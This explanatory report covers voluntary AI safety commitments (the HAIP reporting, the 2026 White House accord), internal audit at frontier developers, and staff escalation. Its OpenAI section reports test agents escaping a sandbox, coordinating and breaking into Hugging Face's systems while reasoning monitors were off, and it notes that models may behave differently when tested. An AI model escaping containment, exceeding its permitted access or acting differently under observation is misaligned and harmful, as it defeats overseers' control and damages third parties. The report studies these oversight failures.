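Through its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the G7, a group of seven large democracies, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began collecting regular public reports from companies on how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reporting cycle, drawing on the reports, a survey of people who work on AI (110 replied) and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the framework.

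By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, a modest number for a process that 57 countries support. Nine were from Japan and seven from the United States. Each organisation was asked 39 questions on topics such as how it identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and some marked several questions "not applicable". The OECD set no length or format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

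This makes the reports hard to compare. A reader who wants to know which companies test for a certain risk before release may find one report about a single model, another about general policy and a third that doesn't cover the subject. This is a serious weakness, because one purpose of the framework was to make companies' practices comparable. Bogen and colleagues also want more verification of the reports' claims. However, they think the loose format allowed very different organisations to take part, from cloud providers to start-ups with fewer than ten employees. They found that writing a report had some value inside companies, because it could prompt staff to coordinate with one another and review how they manage risks. This might improve a company's practice a little even if nobody outside reads the report.

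Independent scorecards avoid the problem of format because the scorer asks every company the same questions. Academic researchers publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the White House study's method and scores developers on 100 indicators. These cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's own capabilities and risks, and how people use it. The index is annual, so readers can follow a company over time, which a one-off study doesn't allow. But it scores transparency, so it doesn't measure conduct either. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who score AI companies almost always find large differences between them and have trouble seeing their internal practices.

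Scorecards might still put pressure on companies. The evidence comes from an older index by Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. A 2024 study by Lauren Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, drew on the group's internal documents and on interviews that included 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies behaved better as a result.

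### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the newest set of promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not just for machines far beyond human ability. The promises therefore apply to models that companies are training and selling now.

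Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. All but Musk's company had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which came fourth and joint fifth in the White House study, did not sign this time.

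The accord's four layers are internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Mascellino, the controls have to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and they cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The third layer is an "auditor or evaluator", a role the accord doesn't define. The board committee has to be independent.

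On paper, the accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments, which mostly listed things to do and named no one to check them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball points out that he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator that might treat a broken public promise as deception. Older laws still apply. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law, which doesn't depend on any pledge.

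The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is following up on the accord. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The table below adds what an outsider could check in each case.

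| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but probably not whether the team has any power |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names the auditor and says what it will examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself |
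| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Very little, and a company that misses the date can say it tried |

The last row uses the wording of the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In early December all five dates were still in the future, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would meet them.

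The accord only partly follows the three recommendations from the White House study. Its dates make it more precise than the 2023 text, at least for the announcements due in December. The commitments are not tailored to the companies, since Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, has the same ones as OpenAI. Public verification is the weakest point. The companies have to announce a roadmap, but none of the five deadlines is for publishing an audit or the board committee's conclusions, so a company could meet all five without the public learning much about its safety.

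### A first step or a substitute

People who follow AI policy disagree about what pledges like these lead to. Optimists think they help companies work out what a safety measure involves before legislators make it compulsory for everyone. Pessimists think politicians will cite the pledges instead of passing a law.

The wording of the pledges supports the optimistic reading. In 2023 the companies said they would follow their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". But these are only statements, and a company that wanted to delay regulation would have good reason to make them.

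Safety frameworks are better evidence because a law followed them. Companies first published them voluntarily, and California can now penalise a frontier developer that breaches its own framework. The law clearly built on existing company practice, but nobody can observe whether California would have acted earlier, or required more, if the companies had promised nothing.

Events in Washington fit the pessimistic reading better, because a voluntary arrangement has replaced a binding one in federal policy, the opposite of what the optimistic reading predicts. President Biden followed the 2023 pledges with an executive order that placed binding requirements on developers. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the pledges remained. In June 2026 he brought back a review of models before release, but made it voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving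 the safety review he abolished*). According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House said in August that it had finished its unpublished rules for this review, but wouldn't say who had seen them or when companies would start using them. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in its absence.

The pledges did not necessarily cause this. Congress was at an impasse before the accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson explained it by saying that technology had overtaken earlier proposals and that consensus was "elusive". A president who opposes regulation may also turn to pledges because there will be no law, in which case the pledges result from the missing law. The EU and California both brought in binding rules while the 2023 pledges were in force, so pledges evidently don't stop legislators who want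 to act. They may matter more where legislators are undecided or looking for a reason to wait.

Some people would be content for the pledge to stay voluntary, and see its use as a substitute for law as an advantage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions open. By contrast, Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks the only way to reduce the risks is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

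Wang and colleagues observe that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules for AI work better. The most useful evidence would probably come from a bill that required what the six companies have promised: an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that means to keep its promise would face few extra costs under such a law, apart from penalties if it failed. If the signatories backed the bill, that would support the view that the accord was a first step. If they lobbied against it and cited the accord as the reason, that would strongly suggest they valued the freedom to stop keeping their promises. Their objections would matter, though, because a company might want to be audited and still think the bill defined "auditor" badly.

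Records of lobbying and legislative debates could help in the same way. If officials repeatedly mention the accord when they drop or weaken a bill, it is working as a substitute for legislation, whatever the companies intended. If drafters borrow its four layers and add penalties, it is working as a first step towards legislation. The accord could also do both, delaying a law for some years and then supplying its text. A law that copied the accord's weak parts would require companies to hire auditors without requiring the auditors to finish their work.

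An earlier sign may come in January, if one of the six companies misses a deadline. The task force could name the company and ask for an explanation, or it could quietly agree on a new date. Since the accord has no penalties, the task force's response would be the first evidence of whether breaking one of these promises has any consequences for a company.

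## How a rigorous internal audit works

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to form internal teams that check their safety controls. The accord doesn't specify how these teams should work, but AI companies can draw on the internal auditing profession's detailed rules on whom auditors answer to, what they may see and how they reach a conclusion.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the term "internal audit". In corporate governance, it means the permanent, independent unit that reports to the board. AI researchers often use it more loosely for any audit that a company's own staff carry out, such as checking one product for bias before its release. A company can run such checks without anyone telling the board whether its risk management works.

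### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the three lines model, which separates operating teams, specialist teams and internal audit. At an AI company, the operating teams include the researchers who train a model and the engineers who maintain its safety filter, which blocks harmful requests and answers. Specialist teams, such as security, compliance and most safety teams, advise and monitor the operating teams and challenge their decisions. According to Schuett, most listed companies use this model, and it is especially popular in finance.

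A safety team that helped decide a model was ready for release can't give the board an independent opinion on that decision, even though its members understand the risks best. According to the IIA, specialist teams are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their testing and advice feed into management's decisions.

For a single safety filter, the work might divide like this:

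| Who | What they find out |
|---|---|
| Engineers who run the filter | Whether it is working today, and how to fix it if it isn't |
| Model evaluators | What share of a fixed set of harmful requests it blocks |
| Red team | Whether a determined attacker can get past it |
| Internal auditors | Whether the evaluators and the red team tested the version that customers use, whether their tests were sound, and whether anyone acted on the results |

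The methods can overlap. An internal auditor with the right skills might also attack the filter, or commission an outside red team to do it, to check whether the company's own test results are reliable. The auditor would not be responsible for fixing the filter.

Boards need this kind of check because most non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear. Schuett compares two reports a board might receive. The chief risk officer, an executive, reports how large the company's risks are. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports how far the board can trust that assessment and might warn, for example, that its method is flawed.

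### What makes internal auditors independent

Internal auditors work for the company they examine, so they need protection from its managers. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board must authorise the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, who reports to it directly and can meet it without senior managers present. According to Wolters Kluwer (2024), the standards also treat two other conditions as essential. The board approves the audit plan, budget and charter, and the auditors have unrestricted access to information, staff and physical property.

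Managers can undermine these protections without openly breaking them. The IIA's examples include handing over documents late, cutting the audit budget until the auditors can't finish their work, and pressing them to change a finding. The standards also leave executives some ordinary influence. The chief audit executive often reports to the chief executive on administrative matters, and senior managers take the lead on the chief audit executive's performance review and pay, with input from the board.

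Auditors can also compromise their independence by examining work they were recently responsible for. If a chief audit executive has temporarily run another activity, the IIA requires an independent third party to oversee audits of that activity for the next 12 months. An AI company that moved a safety researcher straight into internal audit would have a similar problem.

An outsider judging one of the new teams under the accord could start by asking who can dismiss its head. If the executive in charge of AI development can, the team is part of management, whatever the company calls it.

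### An audit from start to finish

Auditors can't examine everything, so they begin by listing what could go seriously wrong and rating each possibility by likelihood and impact. In an illustration by Gomez and colleagues, the danger that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack scores 15 and is rising, while the danger that staff misuse an unreleased model scores 8. Auditors then concentrate on residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are taken into account, so a severe danger with well-tested controls may deserve less of their time than a moderate one with untested controls.

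Next, the auditors list everything they could examine, which they call the audit universe. For the cyberattack risk, they trace how an attack could happen and note each point at which the company could prevent or limit the harm. The company could discover the dangerous capability in testing, decide against release, block harmful answers, notice misuse after release, or contain an attack already under way. Each of these points is an auditable unit, which means an auditor can examine it separately.

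The chief audit executive chooses from this list and proposes a plan to the board, usually covering the next 12 months. In the illustration, the auditors spend 100 days on the company's tests for cyber capabilities, 100 on its safety filter and 80 on its response to incidents. Once the board has approved the plan, a manager can't drop an awkward audit without the board knowing.

During fieldwork, the auditors check whether each control would manage the risk if staff followed it, and whether staff do follow it. A rule that requires a second reviewer may be sensible but widely ignored, or followed by everyone but useless because the reviewers can't see the relevant test results. The auditors read procedures, interview staff, ask them to walk through a process and examine records. The IIA requires auditors to seek evidence for what managers tell them.

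If something is wrong, the auditors write a finding, which conventionally has four parts. In one of Gomez and colleagues' examples, a company can't investigate incidents properly:

- **Criterion:** Investigators should be able to reconstruct what the user and the model wrote during an incident.
- **Condition:** The incident logs don't keep enough of the conversation.
- **Cause:** The company's standard retention rules deleted important data before the investigation.
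- **Effect:** Investigators can't establish what went wrong, so a similar incident is more likely.

The criterion above is an addition, because the original example doesn't state one. Without a written criterion, a manager could reply that the logs work exactly as intended. The cause matters because it points to the remedy. Keeping flagged conversations for 90 days would help every time, whereas telling investigators to work faster might help only once.

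Managers then respond to the finding, and the report lists an owner and a due date for the fix. The auditors can recommend a fix but shouldn't build it, or they would later have to audit their own work. After the due date, they ask for evidence of the fix, such as a flagged conversation from 80 days ago that is still in the logs. If managers reject a serious finding, the chief audit executive has to give the board the facts so directors can decide whether to intervene.

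### Checking a rule by sampling

Suppose a company requires a second person to review every change to its safety filter. Staff made 2,000 changes last year, and the auditor wants to know how often they skipped the review. The auditor draws 59 changes at random and finds proof that a second person approved each one before it took effect.

If staff had skipped the review for 5% of all changes, each change in the sample would have had a 95% chance of passing. The chance of 59 passes in a row would have been:

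0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

This is just under 5%, and a clean sample would have been even less likely with a higher failure rate. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The confidence level describes the method. If a company's failure rate were 5%, the method would wrongly clear it less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this company's rate is below 5%.

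To support the stricter claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 changes without a failure, since 0.99^299 is also just under 0.05. With one failure in 59, the auditor can only say that the rate is below about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to tolerate one failure and still claim a rate below 5% has to plan for 93 changes from the start. Drawing the extra 34 only after a failure turns up would raise the chance of clearing a company with a 5% failure rate to about 7.5%.

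Even with a clean sample, a failure rate just below 5% is possible, which would mean nearly 100 unreviewed changes in the year. If staff skipped the review only once, the chance that this change is among the 59 is about 3%. Random sampling can reliably detect frequent failures but will usually miss a single one, which is a serious limitation when one unreviewed change could switch off the protection against, say, help with biological weapons. The auditor should examine every change that could do this and sample the rest. If the company records approvals in software, a simple program may be able to check all 2,000.

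None of this shows whether the reviews were any good. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after ten seconds can leave the same record as one who spends an hour and finds nothing wrong. To test quality, the auditor could ask an expert to repeat some of the reviews, or could submit deliberately faulty changes in a test environment and count how many the reviewers catch. The auditor also has to draw the sample from the filter's change history rather than the review records.

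Staff shouldn't be able to guess which changes the auditor will pick. In *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia used data from the US audit regulator to study how accounting firms inspect their own work. Partners could often predict when the firm would inspect them and which of their audits it would choose, and their teams put more effort into those audits. Staff at an AI company could likewise put more effort into the safety reviews they expected to be audited if the auditor always looked at, for example, the last week before a major release.

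### Auditing one system before release

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure for internal audit in the looser sense. Auditors examine one product during its development and compare it with the company's own AI principles. The procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper applies it to two imaginary products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

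In the scoping stage, auditors confirm which principles apply and consider who the product could harm. The photo booth seems harmless, since the worst likely outcome is an unhappy customer, but an error by the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family. In the mapping stage, auditors identify everyone involved, interview them and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method long established in aerospace engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the auditors notice that the smile detector may work badly for autistic people and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

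Auditors then collect artifacts, the records the product team should have kept about its data and model. The records for the photo booth show that 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs they expect to cause trouble and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. Finally, in the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The company might release the photo booth after retraining the detector on more varied faces and asking customers to opt in, and it might cancel the child abuse screening tool.

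Raji and colleagues' framework is more specific about ethics than the IIA's standards, and its audits happen early enough to stop a harmful product. But it gives less protection against a company that doesn't want to hear about problems. Auditors may write missing records themselves, and they help draw up the plan for fixing the product. That may be the quickest way to improve the product, but it makes the auditors partly responsible for work they are judging. The framework also lets the company decide which products to audit.

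Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that when a product works better for some groups than for others, a principle such as fairness doesn't specify how small engineers have to make the difference. They suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Both products in their examples were imaginary, so the examples explain the procedure but don't show that it works under commercial pressure.

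The two kinds of internal audit could work fairly well together. A specialist team could take each product through the five stages before release, and internal auditors who report to the board could later check a random sample of releases to see whether the team had followed the stages properly.

### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that frontier developers especially need an internal audit function because their risks are hard to assess and the people who assess them have reasons to be optimistic. Several safety frameworks commit companies to pausing development or release if their protections are inadequate. A pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has an incentive to conclude the protections are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether a company is following its framework or just ticking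 boxes.

Auditors can also examine the company's model evaluations. The company may never have tested for a certain capability, or the results may not predict how the model behaves outside the laboratory. The people who evaluate a model during training are often its builders, and may play down worrying results. Models may also learn to behave differently during tests. An auditor who couldn't design better tests could still challenge the company's choice of tests and its interpretation of the results.

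The other main benefit Schuett identifies is a better-informed board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that it is hard to know whether an internal audit function would have made any difference. Better information might not have been enough, since Altman returned and several of the directors who had removed him left the board. Directors also need support to act on what they know, and a chief audit executive can't give them that. Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a trusted contact for staff who want to report misconduct.

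The argument relies heavily on analogy with other industries, where auditors usually have settled standards to apply. Schuett admits that nobody had yet developed an internal audit methodology for frontier AI and that best practices in AI safety were still emerging. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but experts may disagree about whether those were the right tests, and the auditor's independence from management doesn't settle that scientific question.

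### Four design choices

A company setting up an internal audit function has to decide what the auditors will examine, who they will be, how often they will conduct audits and what they will be allowed to see. Gomez and colleagues set out the options for each decision.

The scope can include controls on the model, on the systems around it and on decisions about it:

| Scope | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | Evidence the auditors need |
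|---|---|---|---|
| Model, such as whether a filter blocks harmful answers | Quickly, as people find new ways around the protections | High: it takes scarce specialists and can delay a release | Test results, logs and sometimes the model itself |
| Systems, such as monitoring or the protection of model weights | More slowly | Medium: many ordinary IT auditors have the skills | Procedures, logs and incident records |
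| Governance, such as who can approve a release | Slowest | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Organisation charts, board papers and interviews |

Auditing only governance is cheapest, but it can miss failures in practice. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known weaknesses in its software unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. An audit of the model alone would miss poor protection against theft of the weights. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination the most robust choice, though also the most expensive.

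A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or keep a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees know how the company works and can see secrets without taking them outside, but the public may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement, which lets the company restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British online bank Monzo did. It used only outside auditors in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

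Deciding how often to audit is difficult because AI companies change so fast. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Frontier developers were releasing major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a company could release three between annual audits. More frequent audits would help, but they take up the time of the engineers responsible for making the models safe. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest model controls, and automated checks where possible. After an incident, auditors could do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

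Updating the plan takes much less effort than doing more audits, because it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time. It can also matter a good deal, because risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. An audit plan from that summer might have had the wrong priorities by the end of the year.

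The sharpest conflict is over access. Auditors are supposed to see everything they need, but a model's weights are easier to steal when more people can reach them. Companies can reduce the risk with time limits, monitored sessions and clean rooms, which are secure environments that auditors can't copy anything out of. If the auditors still can't see enough, they should say their assurance is limited. Documents alone are a poor substitute for seeing how people work. Gomez and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff had systematically failed to follow written procedures.

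### Objections

Many auditors would agree that senior managers can capture an internal audit function. They can do it by befriending the auditors or controlling their careers, without making any threats. The board's power over appointments helps prevent this, as does the duty to tell directors about interference. But these protections do little if the chief executive also dominates the board, which is a real possibility at a company run by its founders. For this reason, Schuett regards external auditors as an important complement to internal audit.

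Developers are likely to worry more about delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He replies that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, but an internal auditor would probably not have caught those mistakes. A better reply is that audits of governance and security can usually go ahead without holding up a release. An audit of the model itself may well cause delay, and a company that accepts the delay could fall behind competitors that don't. This is an argument for a legal requirement that applies to all developers, which Schuett also expects to be necessary eventually.

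Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Companies could teach AI to auditors or auditing to AI specialists, and Schuett recommends a mixture. But turning safety researchers into auditors leaves fewer people doing safety research, and those who stay at the same company can't immediately audit their old team. Outside specialists can fill some gaps. A new audit team will probably have to start with governance and security, where ordinary auditors already have most of the skills, which would leave the hardest questions about the model until later.

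Finally, auditors may spend their time on paperwork. Raji and colleagues, who support internal audits, describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they warn that it can turn into reputation management. Companies may produce tidy records because they know an auditor will read them. Good auditors therefore test the control as well as the record, for instance by repeating a review or asking staff to contain a simulated attack. This takes more time and expertise, so a company with a small audit budget is likely to get an audit that checks only the records.

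### Evidence from other industries

Hardly anyone has studied internal audit at frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere. In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2015), Ege examined whether executives behaved better at companies with stronger internal auditors.

He used confidential survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors on 617 companies between 2000 and 2009, with 1,398 yearly observations. His measure of audit quality combined the auditors' experience, certification and training, the size of the audit function, its relationship with the board's audit committee, and whether the company used it to train future managers. He then searched actions by US authorities and settled shareholder lawsuits for credible allegations that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example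 through fraud or bribery.

Companies with better internal audit had less misconduct, even after Ege controlled for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. Ege estimates that a company one standard deviation above average in internal audit quality was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, compared with an overall rate of 9.9%. For a hypothetical company that is average in every other respect, the dissertation estimates a smaller fall of 0.5 points from 1.6%. The relative reductions are closer, at about 24% and 30%.

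Ege couldn't assign good auditors to companies at random, so well-run companies may have had both better auditors and more honest executives. To address this, he compared companies that had misconduct with similar ones that hadn't. The companies with misconduct had weaker internal audit at the time, and after the misconduct came to light they hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors. This suggests that boards thought auditors mattered, though it doesn't prove they were right. Ege could also count only misconduct that someone had alleged, so he would have missed any that never came to light.

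Ege's most surprising result is that the auditors' competence was associated with less misconduct, but their objectivity wasn't. This may be because reporting lines on paper are a poor measure of objectivity. Ege quotes a director of a Nasdaq company who said that the head of internal audit technically reported to the chair of the audit committee, but "In reality, he reports to the CEO". If many companies were like this one, it would be hard to detect the benefits of real independence in a survey, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that AI companies should worry more about expertise than about reporting lines. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, stresses the joint importance of independence and competence.

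Other results are less encouraging. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* studied companies in Malaysia and measured the quality of their financial reports using abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits. Contrary to expectations, it initially found more of these adjustments at companies with better internal audit. However, Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found internal IT audits can improve information security, which is closer to what AI companies need.

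Competent internal auditors probably reduce ordinary corporate misconduct, but it is less clear how much they would reduce the risks of frontier AI. A fraudulent executive knows about the fraud and may fear that an auditor will find it, whereas a dangerous capability may be unknown to everyone at the company. The evidence therefore applies best to questions of honesty, such as whether a company skipped a promised test or hid a bad result.

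### Which frontier developers have an internal audit function

Schuett reviewed public information up to 2024 and found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. He noted that a company might have one without saying so, or might call it something else. Gomez and colleagues didn't identify a developer with one in December 2025 either, although the EU's code of practice already required signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance.

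These findings need some care for Google, Meta and Nvidia. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so all three very probably have auditors who examine their finances and other business risks. It is unclear whether those auditors also examine dangerous-capability tests, safety filters and release decisions. Extending an existing audit function might be easier than creating one, because the existing function would already have a charter and access to the board, but its staff would still need the technical skills.

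Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team comes close to internal audit in some ways. It has an explicit mandate to show how the company's safety methods could fail, and Schuett mentions its work as an example of what technically skilled auditors might do. But good specialist teams also look for flaws in their colleagues' methods. To count as internal audit, the team would need to report to the board and be able to examine management's decisions as well as the models.

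The accord's deadline should lead some companies to make announcements by the end of December. A company's announcement would be much more informative if the company also published the new team's charter. The charter would show whether the board can protect the team's head from the managers whose work the team will check, and it would reveal little that an attacker could use.

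## What happens when staff report a safety problem

Staff notice most safety problems first, because the engineers who run an AI company's test environment are there every day, while internal auditors might look at it a few times a year. What happens next depends on escalation, the process of getting a problem to someone with the power to act on it. This requires a reporting channel, a recipient with a duty to answer, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's troubles in 2026 show how escalation can fail even at a company with reporting channels and many safety researchers.

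### The parts of escalation

A reporting channel can be a hotline, an online form, a named officer or a manager's inbox. Staff have to know that it exists and what to report through it. At least one channel should bypass their manager, because the manager's decision may be the problem.

The person who receives a safety report needs the power to stop a test, delay a release or pay for a fix. An adviser who can only pass the report on is part of the reporting channel rather than its recipient. The recipient's incentives also matter. A head of product, for example, can stop a launch, but the company will probably judge them by whether it happens.

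Under a **duty to answer**, the person who receives a report must decide by a set date, give reasons and keep a record. The answer can be no, because many reports are mistaken. A manager who checks the problem and explains why the test will go ahead has done the job properly.

**Protection from retaliation** means that the company can't dismiss, demote or sideline people for reporting in good faith. Staff also have to trust this protection, because they decide whether to report a problem before they know how the company will react.

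Without a channel for staff to report safety problems, a company has no record of past warnings, and its internal auditors must find every problem themselves. If the person who receives reports has no power to act on them, the auditors will find sensible warnings that changed nothing, which they can report to the board. If nobody has a duty to answer, the auditors can't distinguish a warning that a manager considered and rejected from one that nobody read. A lack of protection for staff who report is probably the most damaging gap, because frightened staff will also tell the auditors that everything is fine, and the audit will find no problems. Schuett's suggestion that staff could report misconduct to internal audit also depends on staff trusting that they will be protected.

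### The warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by Business Standard, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives some months before July 2026. The employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees, whom the newspaper didn't name, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

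In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could attack computer systems. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have and ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models ran as many separate agents, which found ways out, shared what they learned and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part and that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July.

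Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after one of its monitoring tools raised an alert. It said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI's own account suggests that the two employees had worried about the right thing. The company already used software on many training runs to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI didn't run this software on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because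 the company has since improved its monitoring with hindsight.

Hindsight also makes the executives look worse. Managers at a fast-growing company hear many warnings, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the others proved groundless. It is unclear whether the two employees asked for this kind of monitoring. Still, OpenAI already had the tool and used it elsewhere, so the refusal is harder to defend than if the employees had asked for something new.

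### A warning sign that went no further

OpenAI missed other opportunities besides the emails. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and allowed testing to resume. But the people leading that response either didn't know that the agents had been exchanging messages or didn't understand what it meant. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

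The emails and the May observation failed for different reasons. The emails reached people with the power to act and received an answer, but no recipient could weigh the danger without also worrying about the release date. Yang (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation, cites employees as saying that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A president is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The safety committee of the nonprofit's board is further removed from the business, but its best-known power is to halt a release, whereas the attack came from an internal test.

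In the May case, on the other hand, nobody seems to have rejected anything. The team may not have known that what it had seen was urgent, or whom to tell. Encouraging people to speak up wouldn't have helped much. The team needed a rule requiring staff to report any agent that reached the internet without permission to a specific person within a set time. Whoever restarted the tests also needed to check for such reports first.

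### OpenAI's reply and the changes it announced

In response to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and knew it needed to improve its security faster. Nobody had really disputed that channels existed, since the employees had reached top executives by email.

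OpenAI has been fairly frank about the May observation. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it used "should" instead of "could", which comes closer to admitting that someone ought to have acted sooner.

OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where models of a certain capability can use tools. If the monitoring software detects dangerous behaviour, it pages researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

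The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these changes because it reverses the burden of proof. The two employees had to persuade executives that the testing was dangerous, and the tests continued while they tried. Under the new rule, the activity stops unless someone can show it is safe. The rule is also easy to audit, since an auditor could list the year's severe alerts and check how long the company took to pause each activity or document a reason for continuing.

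However, the rule covers alerts about what a model is doing. It does nothing comparable for an employee who thinks a planned test is badly designed, which is closer to what the two emails were about. The new rules on who can stop a test may help if the person with that power isn't also responsible for the release schedule, but OpenAI's post doesn't say which role has it.

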